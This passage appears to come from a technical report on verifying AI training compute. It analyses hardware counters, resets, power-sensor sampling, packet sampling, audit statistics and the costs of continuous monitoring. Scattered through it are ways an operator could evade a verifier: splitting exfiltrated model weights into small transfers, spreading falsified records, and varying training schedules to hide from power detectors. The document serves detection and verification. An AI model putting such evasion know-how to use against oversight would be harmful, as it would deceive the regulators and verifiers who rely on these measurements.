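One remedy is to count in coarser units. McCloghrie and Kastenholz considered counting network traffic on ports in blocks of 1,024 bytes, but decided against it because the counter on a quiet link would stand still and then jump, making light traffic look like a series of bursts. This matters little for compute, since a busy chip still adds a thousand units per second when the unit is 10¹² FLOP. A total of 10²⁶ FLOP then fits in 47 bits. The hardware has to carry remainders from one program to the next, because rounding down after each would miss much of a job made up of short programs.

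A counter can also measure computation coarsely in clock cycles. At 2 gigahertz, a 64-bit counter of the cycles in which the tensor cores were active would take about 290 years to overflow, though the verifier would still have to convert cycles into operations for the number format used.

Another remedy is to keep the counter as it is and add its increases to a wider total. Software can poll a 64-bit counter every minute and add each increase to a 128-bit integer. Some older network standards did this inside the device, with a 32-bit counter and a second 32-bit number that counted its overflows. *Overflow Counters* (Bierman, 2000) proposed to stop defining such pairs alongside 64-bit counters. The pairs are also awkward to read, because the total is wrong by 2³² if the counter overflows after one half is read and before the other. McCloghrie and Kastenholz mention 96-bit counters as something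 to evaluate for networks of the distant future. A 96-bit counter would already be convenient for compute, since it can hold 7.9×10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 800 times California's threshold.

Floating-point counters can hold very large totals, but they keep a limited number of significant digits. The common 64-bit format represents every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³, about 9×10¹⁵. OpenTelemetry's *Supplementary Guidelines*, written for programmers who use that open-source telemetry standard, give the example of a counter that adds one for every particle a detector registers. When the total reaches 2⁵³, the format cannot represent the next whole number, so the sum rounds back to 2⁵³ and the counter permanently stops rising.

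The effect depends on the size of the additions. Near 10²⁶, neighbouring values in the 64-bit format are 1.7×10¹⁰ apart, and adding less than half of that leaves the total unchanged. One chip performs around 10¹⁶ FLOP in a minute, so a monitor can safely add up per-minute counts in this format. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring values are 9.2×10¹⁸ apart, so adding the same minute of work would not change the total. Even with 50,000 chips at 40% utilisation, which perform 2×10¹⁹ FLOP each second, the accumulator would round each second's work down to 1.8×10¹⁹, and the total would grow 8% too slowly.

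Rounding a stored copy of an exact counter total is much less serious. Prometheus stores readings as 64-bit floating-point numbers, which cannot represent every integer above 2⁵³. A byte counter on a busy 400 Gb/s link passes that value after about 50 hours. From then on, the stored reading may be off by a byte or so, but the errors do not build up because the switch's own total remains exact.

### Counters that stop when full

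Many training clusters connect their servers with InfiniBand instead of Ethernet. InfiniBand's older 32-bit port counters, by contrast, saturate, meaning that they stay at their largest value until someone clears them. Dibbiny notes in *IB/mlx4*, a correction to the Linux driver for Mellanox network adapters, that the InfiniBand specification requires this. Red Hat's *InfiniBand performance counter stops counting at 4.3 billion* describes data and packet counters on such adapters stopping at 4,294,967,295.

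The data counters use units of four bytes, so a full counter represents 17.2 GB. At 400 Gb/s, it fills in 0.34 seconds. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Port Counters* gives the same unit but labels the entries "in bytes", and an inspector who trusted the label could report only a quarter of the real traffic.

Saturation is easier to recognise than overflow, because a reading taken after an overflow gives no sign that anything is missing. A reading of exactly 4,294,967,295 almost certainly means that the port has sent at least 17.2 GB since someone last cleared the counter. But software that simply subtracts one saturated reading from the next gets zero and reports the link as idle, even at full load.

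To get a correct total, the collector has to read and clear the counter before it fills. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *sysfs exposure of port counters useless?* describes a Cisco switch that did this every second and kept 64-bit totals internally. That was often enough for the links in the discussion, which took 5 to 16 seconds to fill a counter. On a fully loaded 400 Gb/s link, clearing the counter every second would record 17.2 of every 50 GB. The setup guide for OpenSM, an open-source manager for InfiniBand networks, has an example configuration that polls every 180 seconds. A 400 Gb/s link can carry 9 TB in that time, and a 32-bit counter would record 0.2% of it.

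Clearing a counter also spoils the next difference calculated by every other program that reads it. In *IB performance stats (revisited)*, Rosenstock (2007) leaves handling of the counters' "stickiness" to the network's performance manager, the central program that collects them.

InfiniBand's 64-bit port counters avoid these problems where they work, but they were optional at first and support was uneven. In *IB 64 bit counter support*, Lameter (2015) proposed that Linux display them, because the 32-bit byte counters could reach their maximum several times a minute. Jason Gunthorpe, another developer, replied that several of the 64-bit counters always showed zero on some systems. Gunthorpe also objected that local software could not rely on the counters because the central manager could clear them at any time. Gunthorpe would have preferred counters that run freely and wrap. Ira Weiny answered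 that 64-bit counters rarely need clearing and that the central manager keeps running totals anyway.

Gunthorpe's design would suit a verifier better because the operator and verifier could both read a free-running 64-bit counter without affecting each other's readings, and the counter would take years to overflow. The counters that always show zero are a separate problem because they look the same as counters on idle links. A verifier can find them by sending a known amount of data through each port before relying on its counter.

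### Resets

A reset returns a counter of any size to zero. This can happen when a switch reboots, an engineer reloads a network driver or a technician replaces a card. A command can also reset counters. NVIDIA's *Port Counters* lists a diagnostic tool option that resets the port counters of an entire InfiniBand network, including the 64-bit ones.

A counter's reading is usually lower after either a reset or an overflow, but the two need different corrections. Suppose a 32-bit byte counter on a 1 Gb/s link shows 3 billion and, 30 seconds later, 0.5 billion. If the counter overflowed, the port sent 1.8 GB. If it was reset, the port sent 0.5 GB plus an unknown amount between the first reading and the reset. The link can carry 3.75 GB in 30 seconds, so both explanations are possible.

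With a 64-bit byte counter, mistaking a reset for an overflow produces an obvious error. If a switch reboots when its counter stands at 10¹⁵ bytes, a monitor that assumes an overflow will calculate that the port sent about 1.8×10¹⁹ bytes in a minute, although a 400 Gb/s link can carry only 3×10¹² bytes in that time. The monitor can safely treat any decrease as a reset or a fault. Broadcom's *How long does it take for a 64-bit counter to wrap?* similarly tells customers that an apparent overflow is more likely to be a bug in the device's counter.

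A 64-bit FLOP counter overflows every few hours, so a decrease between readings could be an overflow or a reset. The previous reading is often enough to tell which. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can add at most 6×10¹⁶ in a minute, about 0.3% of the counter's range. With readings every minute, an overflow is possible only if the previous reading was in the top 0.3% of the range, so a decrease from any lower value must be a reset.

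#### Prometheus's reset rule

Prometheus treats a decrease between two consecutive readings of any counter as a reset, according to its *Query functions* documentation. It adds the new reading in full, as if the counter had restarted from zero, so a drop from 900 GB to 30 GB counts as an increase of 30 GB.

If the decrease was an overflow, this rule misses whatever was added between the previous reading and the counter's maximum value. For the FLOP counter polled once a minute, the loss averages half a minute of work every 5.1 hours, or 0.16%, which is tolerable.

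A real reset loses more data because, as Volz points out, Prometheus can never recover any data the port sent between the last reading and the reset. With one-minute polls at 400 Gb/s, the loss can reach 3 TB. For FLOP counters, the loss depends on how many chips restart after a fault. If only the faulty server restarts, the missing compute is negligible. If every failure made all the chips reload their drivers and reset their counters, one-minute polls would lose an average of 30 seconds in every 18 minutes (Meta's expected interval between failures at 100,000 GPUs), or 2.8%. That is more than three times the 0.8% that a verifier can leave unexplained over a year if it wants to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP on that many chips. Polling every five seconds would reduce the loss to about 0.2%.

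The rule also fails when a counter resets and passes its old value before the next reading. If a counter stands at 100 GB, resets and reaches 150 GB by the next poll, Prometheus detects no decrease and reports an increase of 50 GB. At 400 Gb/s, a counter can climb from zero to 150 GB in three seconds.

Prometheus can also overcount traffic. In the online discussion *Correlation between snmp scrape time and massive rate output for ifHCInOctets*, two Prometheus servers polled the same device at slightly different times and sent their readings to a shared database. When the database placed an older reading after a newer one, the counter appeared to drop, and Prometheus added its entire value as new traffic.

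Summing counters before calculating their rates has a similar effect, so the Prometheus documentation advises calculating each counter's rate first. Suppose the counters on two ports stand at 10 TB each, one counter resets, and both ports then send 1 GB. The sum falls from 20 TB to just over 10 TB. Prometheus would treat this drop as a reset and report more than 10 TB of traffic instead of 2 GB.

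#### Discontinuity markers

A device can prevent most of this confusion by recording when a counter last reset or jumped. McCloghrie calls for such a record wherever a counter can jump without a restart of the device's management software. For network ports, McCloghrie and Kastenholz define one called ifCounterDiscontinuityTime. The collector reads it with the counter at every poll and discards the difference between two readings if the recorded time has changed. The collector also has to check sysUpTime, the time since the management software last restarted. The two checks catch the reset that Prometheus missed, when the counter went from 100 GB to 150 GB.

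OpenTelemetry attaches a start time to each running total. Under its guidelines, a drop in the total with an unchanged start time means the counter has overflowed, while a new start time indicates a restart. NVIDIA's *low frequency secondary telemetry fields* include a similar value, the number of milliseconds since the last clearing, but it applies to physical-link statistics.

Discarding the difference leaves a gap in the record, which matters little on an engineer's graph. A verifier can do better by recording a range. If a counter on a 400 Gb/s port shows 30 GB at the first poll after a reset, and the previous poll was 60 seconds earlier, the port sent between 30 GB and 3 TB. The lower figure relies on the counter restarting from zero, which McCloghrie recommends but does not require.

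The uptime reading can also overflow. It counts hundredths of a second in 32 bits, so it returns to zero after 497 days. In the support forum post *snmp sysUpTime*, AlexanderT describes a switch that had run for 503 days but reported an uptime of six days. A monitor that mistook the overflow for a reboot would discard a valid interval. It can avoid this by checking whether the previous uptime was just under 497 days.

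## Sampling in time and sampling of packets

Many instruments keep no running total. A power meter may report only the value at one moment or the average over a short window. Network switches may sample packets, copying one in every 10,000 and leaving the rest unrecorded. In both cases, a verifier has to infer the whole from a sample. The inference can be very accurate if the timing of the readings or the choice of packets is unrelated to what the cluster is doing.

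### Readings that fall in step with training

Suppose the job in the EasyRider example, which draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, has one-second steps and computes for 70% of each. Its average draw is then 26.6 MW. A meter that takes one instantaneous reading per second will sample the same point in every step, so it will show no sign of a cycle, only a constant 35 MW, which is 32% too high, or a constant 7 MW, which is 74% too low.

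Now suppose the step lasts 1.01 seconds. Each reading falls a hundredth of a second earlier in the step than the one before, and the readings need 101 seconds to work their way through a whole step. The log shows about 71 seconds at 35 MW followed by 30 seconds at 7 MW, a slow rhythm that does not exist in the cluster. This effect is called aliasing. A cycle with frequency f that a meter reads at a rate of r per second appears at the distance between f and the nearest whole multiple of r:

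apparent frequency = |f − k × r|, where k is the whole number that gives the smallest result

If a training cycle repeats 0.9 times per second, a meter that takes one reading per second will show it repeating only 0.1 times per second, or once every ten seconds. To avoid this error, called aliasing, the meter has to take more than two readings per cycle.

Long steps can cause the same problem if polling is slow. Meta's largest run had 20-second steps, so a monitor that polls once a minute would read the power once every three steps. If each step lasted exactly 20.1 seconds, the log would show an apparent cycle of 67 minutes. The average over the full cycle would still be correct, but an hour of data would be too short to cover it. Real steps vary in length, which gradually breaks up such patterns. Taking readings at slightly random times also breaks them up.

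Many meters avoid instantaneous readings and report an average over a window. Averaging suits a verifier who wants total energy, because every moment counts towards the result. But it also shrinks any cycle that is short compared with the window. With a window of w seconds, the fraction of the swing that remains is:

remaining swing = |sin(πfw) / (πfw)|

Averaging over a one-second window completely removes a swing that repeats once per second and leaves 11% of one that repeats 0.9 times per second. It leaves more than 99% of the swing from a 20-second training step.

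*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulates how a power meter's sampling rate and averaging window affect a verifier's ability to recognise training with steps of roughly one second. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training and the threshold gave 1% false alarms, the detector found nearly all training in five-minute recordings if the meter took at least two readings per second, but only 33% at one reading per second. With 20 readings per second, it found 32% when each reading was an average over one second and 94% when the window was half a second. A verifier would therefore need at least two readings per second and a window of at most half a second, which rules out a meter that logs one-second averages.

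Aliasing helped the detector in some of these tests. At two readings per second, the faster training cycles appear at the wrong frequency, but the detector can still find them because it only looks for a periodic signal. An anti-alias filter, which removes fast changes before the meter samples them, would remove those cycles too, and the meter would then need about 3.4 readings per second. However, leaving out the filter can distort the measured signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, sampled a GPU's current about 200,000 times per second without a filter. Aliasing from faster changes added at most 0.32% to the signal's variance during training, but on an idle chip it could add up to 13 times the real variance.

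### Power sensors that measure part of the time

A GPU's built-in power sensor can average over a window shorter than the interval between its readings, which leaves part of the running time unmeasured. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, found this in NVIDIA's A100 and H100, two of the most common data-centre GPUs of the time. They tested more than 70 GPUs with a program that switched the chip between high and low power in a square wave, and compared nvidia-smi's readings with those of an external meter wherever they had physical access to the card.

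Yang and his co-authors used aliasing. On a gaming card, the RTX 3090, a load with a 100-millisecond cycle produced a flat reading halfway between high and low, as expected from a sensor that averages over the full 100 milliseconds between updates. On an A100, the same load produced readings that rose and fell. The sensor was averaging over only part of each interval, and the load's cycle was very slightly off 100 milliseconds, so the averaging window drifted slowly through the high and low phases. They then simulated windows of different lengths to find the one that best reproduced the readings.

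| NVIDIA GPU | Time between updates | Time the sensor measures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50% |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| H100, "instant" reading | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| GH200, GPU activity | 100 ms | 20 ms | 20% |
| GH200, CPU activity | 100 ms | 10 ms | 10% |

Measured power for the same short computation on an A100 could range from 80 to 200 watts, depending on when the measurement window fell. For a load with a 100-millisecond cycle, the errors in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Inserting a few 25-millisecond delays between repetitions, so that the window caught different parts of the load, reduced the standard deviation to below 5%. Across nine realistic programs, repeating runs, shifting their timing and discarding start-up readings reduced the average error from 39% to 5%. The remaining error came mostly from the tolerance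 of the resistor that senses the current, which changes in timing cannot correct.

Less is known about newer chips. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a collection of power recordings from several GPU models, repeats the warning for the A100 and H100. It includes recordings from the H200 but gives no separate coverage figure for that chip. No comparable test of the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and B300, appears to have been published. A verifier should therefore measure the coverage of those chips before relying on their sensors, and the square-wave test is an easy way to do it.

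Even on a well-understood chip, a column labelled "power" can hold different measurements. The H100 also offers an average over the last second, which the ordinary power query returned in the driver versions that Yang and colleagues tested. This average would hide a one-second training step almost completely. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager similarly offers a smoothed reading (field 155) and an instantaneous one (field 157). Wang and colleagues logged field 155 for their inference runs but intend to record field 157 in future, because the smoothing flattens peaks shorter than a second.

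Researchers who need better timing work around the sensors. *Kareus* (2026), a system for reducing the energy used in training, runs each small piece of a computation repeatedly for five seconds, because readings refresh every 100 milliseconds, too slowly to measure a piece that lasts a few milliseconds. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the GPU's energy counter, with the one-second power averages only as a rough check.

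The energy counter works well on AMD's chips. McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, tested it on the Frontier supercomputer. The MI250X GPU's own power reading took a few seconds to reach its full level after a load began, while power calculated from successive readings of the energy counter, which refreshes every millisecond, followed the load within a few milliseconds. Across 512 of these GPUs, aliasing occurred when the load changed faster than about every 4 milliseconds. In theory the counter could resolve somewhat faster changes, but the software was reading 24 sensors per server and could not read them often enough. The separate power sensors on the servers refreshed every 100 milliseconds, so polling them more often only returned the same value.

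However, an energy counter can't account for power use that its sensor doesn't measure. If the counter on an A100 adds up the same part-time readings, its total has the same gaps, even though it looks more authoritative.

For a verifier measuring a whole cluster's energy use, the blind spots matter less than one might expect from the 25% figure. Each sensor starts its cycle when its machine boots, and users cannot synchronise the sensors. Across 50,000 GPUs, the sampling windows should therefore fall at more or less random points in the training step. If each GPU's reading had an independent error with a standard deviation of 30%, the standard error of the cluster average would be about 0.13%. Resistor errors may also average out over many chips, though Yang and his co-authors caution that this is not guaranteed. The blind spots are a much bigger problem for a short job on a few GPUs.

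Estimates of compute from tensor core activity also involve sampling. The hardware averages activity over the interval between readings, but the clock speed needed to convert it into FLOP is read at a single instant. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, saw an H100's clock range from about 1,200 to 1,560 megahertz during a single sustained matrix multiplication. They also recorded a GB200 every second for 50 minutes, then discarded readings to simulate slower polling. With one reading every 30 seconds, the estimated utilisation was within 0.22 percentage points of the one-second figure at 95% confidence, a relative error of 0.4% given utilisation of about 55%.

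Polling more slowly than this is unwise because the hardware average covers at most 30 seconds. The low error also depends on a long record. In a training run on 6,144 GPUs, the correlation between this estimate and the one from the training software was 0.72 at individual moments, but 0.98 when Pedersen and colleagues averaged both over whole jobs.

### Bursts on the network

Network traffic changes much faster than power readings can. A microburst is a traffic spike that fills a link, usually for less than a millisecond. A 400 Gb/s link that is full for 200 microseconds carries 10 MB. A monitor that reads the switch's queue length once per second has a 0.02% chance of catching that burst. For readings at a fixed interval, the chance of catching a single event is its length divided by the interval, if the event is shorter than the interval and its timing is unrelated to the readings.

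AI training traffic is also bursty, but far more regular than ordinary data-centre traffic. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured one iteration of a 145-billion-parameter model and found a regular on-off pattern. The GPUs process a batch in smaller pieces, called micro-batches, and each micro-batch produces one block of communication on the forward pass and another on the backward pass. A job with 16 micro-batches would show 32 blocks per step. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) profiled a 7-billion-parameter model and found that bandwidth demand between pods surged at particular points in the iteration, with the highest peaks where several flows overlapped.

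*Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) reports that some of these transfers, the flows between replicas of a model, can reach gigabytes, and that transmission rates in real training traces were stable 98.8% of the time. A 1 GB flow takes 20 milliseconds at 400 Gb/s, a hundred times as long as the burst above. A gauge read once per second has only a 2% chance of catching any one occurrence, but the flow recurs in every step, so a monitor has thousands of chances a day.

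### One packet in many

At 400 Gb/s, a link carries about 33 million packets per second if each packet is 1,500 bytes long. Copying all of them for analysis takes a lot of resources, so operators commonly use two techniques that need fewer.

With sFlow, a switch samples packets at random, on average one in every N, and sends the first part of each to a collector, along with the sampling rate and the switch's port counters. The collector reads the source and destination addresses and multiplies by N to estimate the total traffic between any two addresses. NetFlow, which Cisco developed, groups packets into flows. All packets with the same source, destination, port numbers and protocol belong to one flow, and the router counts the flow's packets and bytes. It exports a record when the flow ends or reaches a time limit. If the router counts every packet, even a tiny flow leaves a record. Busy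 routers often build the records from sampled packets, and then a flow appears only if the router samples at least one of its packets.

Flow records lose most of the timing within a flow, but they still show which endpoints communicate with each other. *LLMPrism* (2025) uses network flow data to reconstruct the timeline of a training job without access to the customer's code. This is possible because GPUs in training communicate within fixed groups.

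The chance that sampling notices a transfer follows from a short calculation. If a switch picks each packet with probability p, it passes over a given packet with probability 1 − p. If the choices are independent, it passes over all n packets of a transfer with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one is therefore:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The expected number of samples is n × p. The results below assume a sampling rate of one in 10,000 and 1,500-byte packets.

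| Size of transfer | Packets | Expected samples | Chance of at least one sample | Error in estimated volume (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 667 | 0.07 | 6% | Too few samples |
| 10 MB | 6,667 | 0.7 | 49% | Too few samples |
| 100 MB | 66,667 | 6.7 | 99.9% | Too few samples |
| 1 GB | 667,000 | 67 | Practically certain | ±24% |
| 1 TB | 667 million | 67,000 | Practically certain | ±0.8% |
| 4 TB | 2.7 billion | 267,000 | Practically certain | ±0.4% |

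As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detection requires about 3/p packets, which here is 30,000 packets or 45 MB. The chance depends on the number of packets, not the speed of the transfer, so sending 1 TB over a month gives the same 67,000 samples as sending it in a few minutes. On networks that allow 9,000-byte packets, the same data takes only a sixth as many packets, which reduces the samples from 1 TB to about 11,000.

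A collector can sample packets from a large transfer without the verifier recognising the transfer. If 1 TB leaves as a million transfers of 1 MB, each to a different address, the collector still receives about 67,000 samples, but nearly every one is the only sample for its address, and none would look unusual on its own. The verifier has to add up the samples by source, or over a longer period, before the 1 TB total stands out.

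### The error in a sampled volume

To estimate the volume of a transfer, the collector multiplies the number of samples by N and by the packet size. The number of samples varies by chance. If the expected number is k, its standard deviation is about √k when p is small, so the relative standard deviation is 1/√k. For a 95% confidence interval:

relative error ≈ ±1.96 / √k

An estimate based on 67 samples has an error of ±24%, and one based on 67,000 has an error of ±0.8%. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The total volume of traffic on the link hardly matters, so a hundred samples give an error of about 20% on both quiet and busy links.

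The rule assumes that the switch picks packets independently and at the rate it reports, and that there are enough samples (at least a few dozen) for the bell curve to be a good approximation. It also assumes that the switch delivers every sample it takes. A switch with an overloaded processor may drop some samples. The estimate is then too low, and the error margin does not account for this.

Packets also have to be similar in size. If half are 64-byte acknowledgements and half are 1,500-byte data packets, the error grows by about 36%, because the volume estimate depends heavily on how many large packets happen to be sampled. In general, the error is multiplied by √(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of packet size divided by the mean.

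A packet that crosses three sampling switches has three chances to be sampled, which raises the probability of detecting the 1 MB transfer from 6% to 18%. But a collector that adds up the estimates from all three switches will count the traffic three times.

Port counters give a more accurate total for a link, while sampling adds a breakdown by source and destination. A 100 Gb/s link at full load carries about 1.08 petabytes a day, and the error in the sampled total is only about 250 GB. A 4 TB copy of a model's parameters is well above this error, but it may still be within the normal variation in a site's traffic, which a higher sampling rate does not reduce.

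### Random checks of stored records

The same formula applies to audits. A verifier may have a huge archive of records and only enough time to check a few of them. In the audit version of the formula, the share of false records takes the place of the sampling rate, and the number of checks takes the place of the number of packets:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number of checks)

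*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes random sampling to verify the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre. The verifier stores a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the content. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data for a rerun in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks find at least one of them with a probability of 96%. This probability is the same whether the archive holds a million records or a billion.

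The size of the archive does affect the share of records that a given violation takes up. Suppose the false records cover a 4 TB transfer, and all records are the same size. In a day's traffic on the fully loaded 100 Gb/s link, they make up 0.37% of the records, and 3,200 checks would miss them all only about once in 140,000 audits. If the operator spreads the transfer over a year and the verifier makes 3,200 checks for the whole year, the chance of detection is only 3%. Making 3,200 checks every day restores the original odds but requires 365 times as many checks.

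The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false record. If it does so only half the time, the effective share of false records falls to 0.05% and the 96% drops to 80%. Honest records can also fail a check, because rerunning an AI computation does not always give exactly the same output. If one honest record in a thousand fails this way, 3,200 checks produce about three failures at a site where nothing is wrong, and a site that falsifies 0.1% of its records would produce only about three more. The verifier then needs many more checks, or a closer look at each failure, to tell the two sites apart.

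### When the samples are not random

All of these probabilities depend on random selection. Some devices instead pick every 10,000th packet, which is simpler and usually gives similar results. But training traffic repeats, and if each cycle contains an exact multiple of 10,000 packets, the device will pick packets from the same positions in every cycle, which is the packet equivalent of aliasing. Packets in the other positions will never appear in the sample, however long the monitor runs.

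If an operator can predict which records the verifier will check, it can falsify only the others, and no number of checks will find a false one. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier receives the hashes as the traffic passes and only later chooses which to check, so the operator has to commit to each record before knowing whether it will be checked. Power sensors that measure for 25 milliseconds in every 100 lack comparable protection because their measurement windows recur on a fixed schedule.

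Correlated samples are a less obvious problem. Suppose a verifier checks 32 blocks of 100 consecutive records, for convenience, instead of 3,200 separate records. If the false records are scattered evenly, the chance of detection is about the same. If they come from a few long transfers and fill whole blocks, all 100 checks in a block have the same outcome, so the verifier has in effect made 32 checks and the chance of detection falls from 96% to 3%.

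Detection results in the power simulations were correlated over time. One way of varying the training schedule hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. If each of the 288 windows in a day gave an independent 27% chance of detection, practically no run would go undetected all day, but 13% of the simulated runs did. Each run kept the same basic rhythm all day, and at some rhythms the detector succeeded in only 1 to 7% of windows, close to its false-alarm rate of 1%, so observing those runs for longer added little information.

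Samples from the same few links have a similar weakness. Because GPUs in training communicate within fixed groups, the traffic on a given link tends to change little throughout a job. Watching 10 links out of 100 for another month measures those 10 more precisely but reveals almost nothing about the other 90. If the traffic that matters crosses only one link, a verifier who has chosen 10 at random has at most a 10% chance of detecting it, even if the switches copy every packet.

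Choosing a new set of 10 links at random each day would raise this chance to 96% over 30 days if the traffic continues throughout. For a single transfer that ends within minutes, such as the theft of a model's parameters, the chance is still 10%.

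## Continuous monitoring compared with polling

Continuous monitoring can mean readings that a device streams every second or so, messages it sends when something changes, data that switches add to each packet, a log of every exchange between chips, or a full copy of the traffic. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, these produce from about a terabyte to hundreds of exabytes of data a day. The extra detail helps engineers find faults, but a poll every minute is enough for a verifier who only wants to know how much compute a training run used.

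### Forms of continuous monitoring

Many switches can stream readings through gNMI. The collector opens a connection and subscribes to particular values, such as the number of bytes a port has sent. The switch then sends each value either at a fixed interval (sample mode) or when it changes (on-change mode). On-change mode suits values that rarely change, such as whether a link is working. A busy port's byte counter changes millions of times per second, so it needs sample mode.

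Sample mode misses the same short bursts as polling at the same interval, but the switch doesn't have to process requests, so it can usually send readings more often. On-change messages depend on how quickly the switch's software detects a change, and a link that fails and recovers within milliseconds may not trigger one. If the collector receives no messages, it could be because nothing has changed or because the connection has failed. To reduce this uncertainty, the collector can request a heartbeat, a message that repeats the current value at long intervals.

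In-band network telemetry records what happens to individual packets. The first switch on a packet's path adds a short instruction to it, and each switch appends data such as its own identifier, the time and the length of its queue. The last switch strips all this out and sends it to a collector, so an engineer can see which route the packet took and where it waited. The method doesn't cover NVLink traffic within a rack, and if a switch drops a packet, the telemetry in it is lost too. It also uses network capacity. If three switches each add 20 bytes to a 1,500-byte packet, the packet grows by 4%. A full 400 Gb/s link would then generate about 2 GB of telemetry per second, which is a good reason to apply the method only to selected packets.

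GPUs in training exchange most of their data through collective operations, in which every member of a group takes part, for example to add up gradients. On NVIDIA hardware, these operations usually run through the NCCL software library. NVIDIA's *Real-Time Performance Monitoring and Faster Debugging with NCCL Inspector and Prometheus* describes a plug-in that tracks the type, size, duration and bandwidth of these operations on every GPU. In its original mode, the plug-in writes a file for each GPU, which engineers analyse later. A newer live mode writes only summary figures for each type and size of operation to a file, which it overwrites every three seconds in NVIDIA's example. If Prometheus collected that file once a minute, it would miss 19 of every 20 versions, so it would collect periodic samples rather than a complete log.

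A log of completed operations also has no entry for one that gets stuck. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's solution, a modified NCCL that records the progress of unfinished operations every 100 milliseconds. It counts how many pieces of data the GPU has prepared, how many the network card has sent and how many the receiver has acknowledged. If the GPU has prepared more than the card has sent, the problem is probably in the network or at the receiving end. But these logs only cover traffic that goes through NCCL. A program that copies files off a server doesn't use it, so stealing a model's parameters that way would leave no entry.

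Full capture copies every packet on a link, so it preserves the most information about the traffic. However, encryption can make the contents unreadable, and the packets contain little evidence of what the chips calculated between exchanges.

### The argument for continuous monitoring

The argument for continuous monitoring assumes that the events that matter are short, that periodic readings hide them, and that someone can collect and read the extra data in time. NVIDIA makes a similar argument for its own streaming products. It says network problems can appear and disappear within milliseconds, so a monitor that queries devices every few seconds or minutes may miss them while GPUs wait for data.

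Whether the important events are short depends on the purpose of the monitoring. The Beam model's first training phase took 21.9 days, so a monitor polling once a minute would have taken about 31,500 readings. If those readings came from reliable counters, polling more often would add almost nothing to the accuracy of the total.

Two 100 Gb/s edge links can carry a stolen 4 TB model out of the cluster in 160 seconds. A monitor that polls the outbound counters every minute would detect the transfer, but up to 1.5 TB could leave before the first reading that shows it. An alert after 15 seconds would limit the loss to about 375 GB if the security team could cut the connection immediately. The intruder's login may take less than a second, and only an event log would record it.

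Faults vary in how long they last. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin et al., 2025) reports that performance problems in Alibaba's training jobs always persisted until someone fixed them. But *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng et al., 2026) describes a Tencent job on 4,096 GPUs in which steps often took more than twice as long as they should have. These spikes wasted 23,758 GPU-hours, 7% of the job's compute. In another Tencent job, one part of a step, which normally takes about 0.1 seconds, took 6.3 seconds because the software had stopped to compile code, and the job returned to normal a few steps later.

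Polling a gauge at intervals misses short events, but polling a counter loses only their timing, because counters keep running totals. In one of NVIDIA's own examples, engineers noticed irregular drops in bandwidth on a supercomputer and traced them to a faulty switch port using counters of retransmitted packets and transmission errors. Slow polling would have picked up the same evidence.

Over nine months in an Alibaba cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, monitors that mostly read the hardware about once per second were enough to diagnose only 29.6% of performance problems, according to Guan and colleagues. Another 63% required offline experiments, which took days to months, and 7.4% remained unexplained. However, about two-thirds of the problems that the monitors could not diagnose came from configuration errors or customers' code. Reading the hardware more often would not have revealed these,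 so most of the gap comes from what the monitors measured rather than how often they measured it.

### Costs at 100,000 GPUs

Whether anyone can collect and read the data depends mainly on its volume. The values in the table are published figures scaled up in proportion to the number of GPUs, assuming four-second training steps, as in Zhou and colleagues' calculations.

| Data | Per GPU | 100,000 GPUs, per day |
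|---|---|---|
| Nine basic readings per second, 16 bytes each | 144 bytes/s | 1.2 TB |
| Log of collective operations (Deng and colleagues) | 3.5 kB/s | 30 TB |
| Summaries of GPU activity (Zhou and colleagues) | 4.7 kB/s | 40 TB |
| Current samples, 200,000 per second, two bytes each | 400 kB/s | 3.5 PB |
| Raw traces of GPU activity (Zhou and colleagues) | 2.7 MB/s | 23 PB |
| Detailed profiling (Guan and colleagues) | 100 MB/s | 860 PB |
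| In-band telemetry, 60 bytes on every packet at 400 Gb/s | 2 GB/s | 17 EB |
| Full capture of the compute network at 400 Gb/s | 50 GB/s | 430 EB |

Basic readings need little bandwidth or storage. The whole cluster would send about 115 megabits per second, and a 90-day run would fill about 112 TB. Sampling the current as fast as Kimpson did would produce only 13 megabits per second for a four-GPU tray, well within the capacity of its 1 Gb/s management port, but 90 days of samples from the whole cluster would take up 311 PB. Detailed profiling would overload the port itself, because a tray would generate 3.2 Gb/s, more than three times what the port can carry. Full capture is more practical at the edge, where a busy 100 Gb/s link carries only about a petabyte a day.

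Operators reduce the volume of monitoring data by summarising it before they send it. Tencent's system records every kernel (a program that runs on a GPU) and its duration. Training repeats the same kernels many times, so the system groups similar durations and keeps only the count, the median and the 99th percentile of each group. This shrinks the kernel data from 10 MB to 2.7 kB per GPU per step. The summary still shows that a kernel was unusually slow on one GPU, but not exactly when.

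For an outside verifier, retention matters as much as collection. ByteDance deletes its collective-operation logs after one day. NVIDIA recommends keeping detailed data in fast storage for one to two weeks, then moving it to cheaper storage for months or years. NVIDIA's design also allows a central gateway to filter and sample the data before storage, so the stored record may be incomplete even if collection was complete. A verifier who visits once a month would need to agree with the operator in advance on what data the operator keeps.

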